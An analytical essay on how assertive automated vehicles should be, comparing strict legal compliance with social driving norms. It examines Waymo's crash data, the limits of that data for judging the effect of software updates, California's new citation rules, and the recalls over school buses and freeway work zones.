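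This does not settle the case of the delivery truck. Many people would say that a driver ought to go around it, but California's written rule forbids it, and the paper does not rank one above the other. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) leaves a similar gap. It includes both formal and informal traffic rules in its definition of socially compliant driving, but a car cannot obey both a 65 mph limit and a custom of driving at 75.

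The paper also does not specify who decides what society expects. It states that there is "no one source" for normative expectations and lists laws, training materials, research, interviews and casual conversations as places to find them. It calls for the public, policymakers and companies to build consensus but gives nobody the final say, so in practice the company that writes the software must choose until someone else does.

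The paper borrows one useful test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Most people are drivers, passengers and pedestrians at different times. Someone who did not know whether they would be in the car or the crosswalk would have little reason to accept a planner that counted only the passenger's delay.

### Copying nearby drivers

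Another way to learn what people expect is to watch them. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a planner that copies nearby drivers when they agree. It measures features such as speed and direction and adds a penalty of the form

β × (difference from the other cars' average) / (variance among the other cars)

where β sets the strength of the pressure to conform. When the other drivers are all doing much the same thing, the variance is small and the penalty is large. When they behave differently from each other, the penalty is small and the car mostly follows its own plan.

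In one simulation, the car's sensors could not detect a stalled vehicle. The ordinary planner crashed into it, but the copying planner avoided it by swerving as other cars did. The copying planner also moved over for an ambulance, although it had no rule requiring this. When all the other cars were speeding, it sped up too, but stayed slower than they were. In another test, it followed three cars off the highway at the wrong exit.

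The swerve is the best argument for copying other drivers, because they had noticed a danger that the car had not detected. The ambulance case is also strong, since copying helped the car obey a law. Neither case supports speeding. The car already has the speed limit in its data, and other drivers exceeding the limit does not show that obeying it is dangerous.

Drivers can also agree because they are copying each other. If five cars pass a waiting pedestrian, the first driver may have made a mistake that the other four repeated. A self-driving car that treated these as five independent judgements would pass the pedestrian too. The problem could grow as robotaxis become more common, because they might copy cars running the same software.

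Landolfi and Dragan also surveyed people who had watched the simulations. In a version without the crash, 83% preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. The reported statistics imply that only 12 people took part, so this is weak evidence about what the public would accept.

### The case for strict compliance

The strict alternative is to obey every explicit traffic rule unless breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. In 2016, Gerdes had suggested that automated cars weigh traffic laws against other goals, but he later adopted the strict view in his work with Ford, which produced the paper by D'Amato and colleagues. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he said that automated cars have no legal basis for speeding just because people do.

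Traffic laws have a public authority that the weights in a car's planning software lack. Legislatures pass laws openly, courts interpret them, and voters can replace the lawmakers, whereas a company can change its software privately. D'Amato and colleagues add that automated cars that obey the law give governments more control over safety, because lowering a speed limit would directly change how the cars drive, while human drivers might ignore it.

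Traffic laws also protect people who never agreed to the company's choices. Cyclists and pedestrians gain little from a robotaxi passenger's faster trip and cannot negotiate with the software driving the car, but because of the law, they at least know what they are entitled to expect.

The size of the fleet strengthens the argument. If each crossing of a double yellow line carries the one-in-a-million risk from the table, a person who crosses once a week would expect a collision about once in 19,000 years, but a fleet making 1,000 crossings a day would expect one about every three years. A thousand human drivers each crossing once a day would create the same total risk, but in a fleet one company makes the decision for every car, can foresee the result, and may repeat the same mistake everywhere if it has underestimated the danger.

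US regulators took a strict view of Tesla's rolling stops. Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, had an option to roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The option worked only where the speed limit was 30 mph or lower, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. In early 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to it. The restrictions probably removed much of the danger, and a human driver was there to supervise, but rolling through saved only a little time.

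A common reply is that the law works differently in practice. Gerdes and Thornton noted that drivers would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles an hour over the limit, and that normal travel times depend on this leeway. Cars that followed every rule could slow traffic and lose public support. This is a good reason to change a rule, but a weaker one for a company to ignore it. California could add an exception for obstructed lanes, and D'Amato and colleagues urge developers to take such problems to regulators. But every blocked street would remain a problem until the law changed.

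Strictly obeying traffic rules can also be dangerous. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) argues that manufacturers should not put obeying the law first when doing so would cause accidents, and that lawmakers should either specify what cars may do or allow some leniency. Google once programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit when this made them safer, according to Gerdes and Thornton. The safety argument supports speeding only when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous, so it does not justify speeding to save time on an empty road.

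Some experts think a self-driving car should sometimes break a traffic rule. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 specialists a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbade overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had an important meeting. Only one person, the group's sole legal specialist, said the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, partly because following closely could distress the cyclist and holding up traffic could create other risks.

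The 17-to-1 split does not measure support for breaking the rule, because the researchers asked what would happen next and some participants never said what should happen. Others expected a human to take over and pass the cyclist, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do. One expert thought overtaking would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was travelling below 10 mph. The participants put safety first and generally treated obeying traffic rules as conditional, but they may not represent the wider field because the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and referrals.

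The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, and its Scottish counterpart asked in a 2018 public consultation whether automated cars should ever mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit within accepted tolerances, or edge through pedestrians. They asked separately about mounting the kerb to avoid collisions, to let emergency vehicles pass and to keep traffic moving, so people could accept it in an emergency without also accepting it as a way to save time.

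The question about edging through pedestrians was the hardest because answering it meant deciding whether it is acceptable to expose a person who does not move to some chance of injury. Pedestrians give way in the game of chicken because of that chance. Edging forward puts them at risk to save the car's passengers time, but a car that never does it might be stuck outside a stadium until the crowd clears.

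## What crash data and enforcement show about the more assertive driving

Margines claimed that assertiveness made Waymo's cars safer than the more timid ones they replaced. Crash data could in principle be used to test that claim. Waymo publishes a good deal of it, and its safety record is strong, but the published figures compare its cars with human drivers, not with its earlier cars.

### Waymo's crash record

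By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
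| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal regulators require of self-driving companies. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those rates are probably too low. The comparison leaves out freeways.

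The reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers has grown with each update. It was 91% over nearly 100 million miles by mid-2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). Waymo later reported 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220.6 million, the latter through March 2026. These increases don't show that the cars became safer as they became more assertive, because each figure is a running total that includes years of older driving and is based on very few serious crashes. The published rates and percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three by June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The rise from 94% to 95% means only that the cars drove another 51 million miles without a fourth serious crash. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85%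 to 99%.

The types of crash are more informative, because badly judged assertiveness ought to cause crashes with pedestrians and with other vehicles at intersections, and both remain rare. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and hesitation is a more likely cause of them than assertiveness, though the published counts don't show which car was in front.

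Outside researchers found a similar result for an earlier period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only the 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The data end in 2024, so they mostly cover Waymo's driving before the change or in its early stages.

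### What the critics dispute

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed independent researchers who were not yet convinced. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, objected that Waymo controls what it releases and that its cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways, which partly answers the objection about low-speed streets.

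Koopman noted that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with no passengers, so fewer people are in the cars to be hurt. Waymo replied that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's advantage.

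Deaths are harder to assess. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles was a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. At the average rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.6, and the chance of two or more is 47%, so the count provides almost no evidence either way. Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, all agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough to settle the matter.

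The criticism most relevant to assertive driving concerns software updates. Liu doubted that it was fair to combine several software versions into one safety record. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a new version could be much more dangerous than the last. Waymo says that pooling versions is normal practice in vehicle safety research and that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. It relies on testing before release to show that each new version is safe. Koopman's reset would limit the record to the software currently on the road, but it would leave very few crashes to analyse.

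### Why the totals cannot isolate assertiveness

If the new driving style had raised Waymo's injury-crash rate by 20%, from 0.56 to 0.67 per million miles, the rate would have gone from 85% lower than human drivers' to 82% lower. Waymo could still truthfully report that its cars were far safer than human drivers, and few readers would notice the difference.

Changes in where the cars drive can have an equally large effect. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If a fleet shifted from 70% of its miles in Phoenix and 30% in Los Angeles to the reverse, its overall rate would rise by 18% even if the cars drove the same way.

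The actual mix of Waymo's driving has changed too. Phoenix accounted for 37% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026 but only 23% of those added in the following three months. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and when a trip moves onto a freeway, some of its miles drop out of the comparison. The cars now use two generations of hardware and software. The human benchmark's serious-injury rate also fell, from 0.23 per million miles in the March figures to 0.21 in the June figures.

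Subtracting the March totals from the June ones gives a rough picture of recent driving, with about 25 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, or 0.49 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. The shift away from Phoenix should have pushed the rate up, so the drop is mildly reassuring. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Waymo may later add or reclassify crashes. The earlier total also includes a lot of assertive driving, so this doesn't compare crash rates before and after the change.

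### How many miles a proper test would need

A proper test would compare two periods of equal mileage, one before the change and one after. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a 20% rise, the number of crashes expected in each period at the old rate must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2(√1.2 − 1)²) ≈ 430

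where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% and 80% requirements. The square root appears because the square root of a random count varies by about the same amount whether the count is large or small.

Dividing 430 by a crash rate gives the miles needed. The table uses Waymo's overall rates to June 2026, and the last column assumes its cars keep driving 50.7 million miles a quarter.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles needed in each period | Time needed for each period |
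|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 39 billion | About 190 years |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.5 billion | About 7 years |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 640 million | About 3 years |

A growing fleet would shorten these times, but it cannot add miles to the period before the change. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. At the overall injury rate, that distance would produce about 34 crashes, less than a tenth of the number needed. Even if Waymo drove an unlimited distance from now on, a comparison with those 34 crashes could reliably detect only a rise of about 50% or more in the crash rate.

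If Waymo published miles and crashes for each software version, city and road type, researchers could compare old and new software on the same streets in the same weeks. The comparison would be better if Waymo assigned new versions to cars at random during a gradual release, because the two groups would then face similar traffic. Crashes would still be scarce, since a version that ran on the whole fleet for a month would have about 11 injury crashes.

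Counting near misses would help with the scarcity of data. If Waymo's cars forced another driver to brake hard 100 times per million miles, a rate invented for illustration, each version would need only 4.3 million miles, about a week of the fleet's driving. Researchers would have to show that fewer near misses meant fewer injuries. They would also need to know whether the Waymo had the right of way and how large a gap it had accepted, since they couldn't tell from hard braking alone who had misjudged the situation.

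### The enforcement gap and how California closed it

Police records could reveal illegal driving that doesn't end in a crash. Until July 2026 they were of little use in California because officers could not ticket a car without a driver, as the San Bruno stop had shown. A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, led to new rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on April 28, 2026, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026).

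Since July 1, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer can tell the remote operator that a notice is coming and leave it in the car with the registration papers, give it to a company representative at the scene, or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the driving put people at risk and marked the notice for priority review. A company that misses the deadline can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

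Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice informs the DMV, which controls the company's permits and can respond to repeated or severe violations with "incremental enforcement actions", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. This suits a fleet better than a small fine for each offence, which might not persuade the company to fix its software.

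Neither the DMV nor Waymo appears to have published a count of notices by early December 2026. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reported 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, but all of them were for illegal parking, so they are not evidence of how the cars make turns or choose gaps in traffic.

A count of notices would also need careful interpretation, because officers see only a fraction of violations and each notice records only an allegation. The count would rise as the fleet grew. To connect notices to assertive driving, researchers would need the type of violation, the miles driven and the software version.

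### School buses

In December 2025, Waymo issued a formal safety recall to update its cars' software after they had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Federal regulators had opened an investigation that October. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed software update might be responsible. Waymo did not address that possibility directly when Zipper asked, but Victor said every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

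This case is plausibly linked to the tuning. Waymo had made its cars readier to go around stopped vehicles such as delivery trucks, and a car that failed to recognise the signals of a school bus letting children off might go around it too. But a more cautious car could also have failed to recognise the signals, and nobody outside Waymo has shown which update, if any, caused the problem.

Social norms do not excuse failing to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. The law requires drivers to stop, and most of them know why the rule exists.

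### Freeways in November 2026

Waymo's problems on freeways led to much stronger action. On November 9, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents listed eight other closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

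Another Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280, where highway patrol officers were holding back traffic while debris was cleared. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitating, and falling back when officers swerved to close the gap. It had briefly driven onto the shoulder. Potter dates this to November 6, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, places it on November 10, which fits Rivers's account. No citation was reported.

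The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting November 11. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted by Rivers, because they kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The ban became public on November 17, and Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. The ban was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. By December 5, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the ban.

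Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy so far has been to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

Nothing published links the work-zone incidents to the assertiveness tuning. A car that fails to detect a lane closure will drive into the closed lane however cautiously it takes turns. Making it wait for longer gaps in traffic would not prevent this, and might not even slow the car down, because a closed lane often looks like an open lane with no traffic.

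The traffic break is less clear-cut. The car apparently failed to recognize that the patrol cars were holding everyone back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalled being confused by a first traffic break but staying behind the police because common sense suggested it. A person can work this out without knowing a specific rule for traffic breaks. A more cautious car might have made the same mistake and still waited, so a greater readiness to pass slow vehicles could have turned the error into an attempt to overtake. This suspicion is reasonable, but Waymo has not released the data needed to check it.

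Hand signals raise a similar problem. A driver has to recognise who is directing traffic and whether a gesture is meant for them, and, if told to stop, keep waiting even when the light turns green. Hogan added that the car may lose sight of the officer or be waved on by someone without authority. A misread signal could be more dangerous if the software moves off promptly, but the recall describes a failure to obey police, and no published evidence shows that the tuning contributed to that failure.
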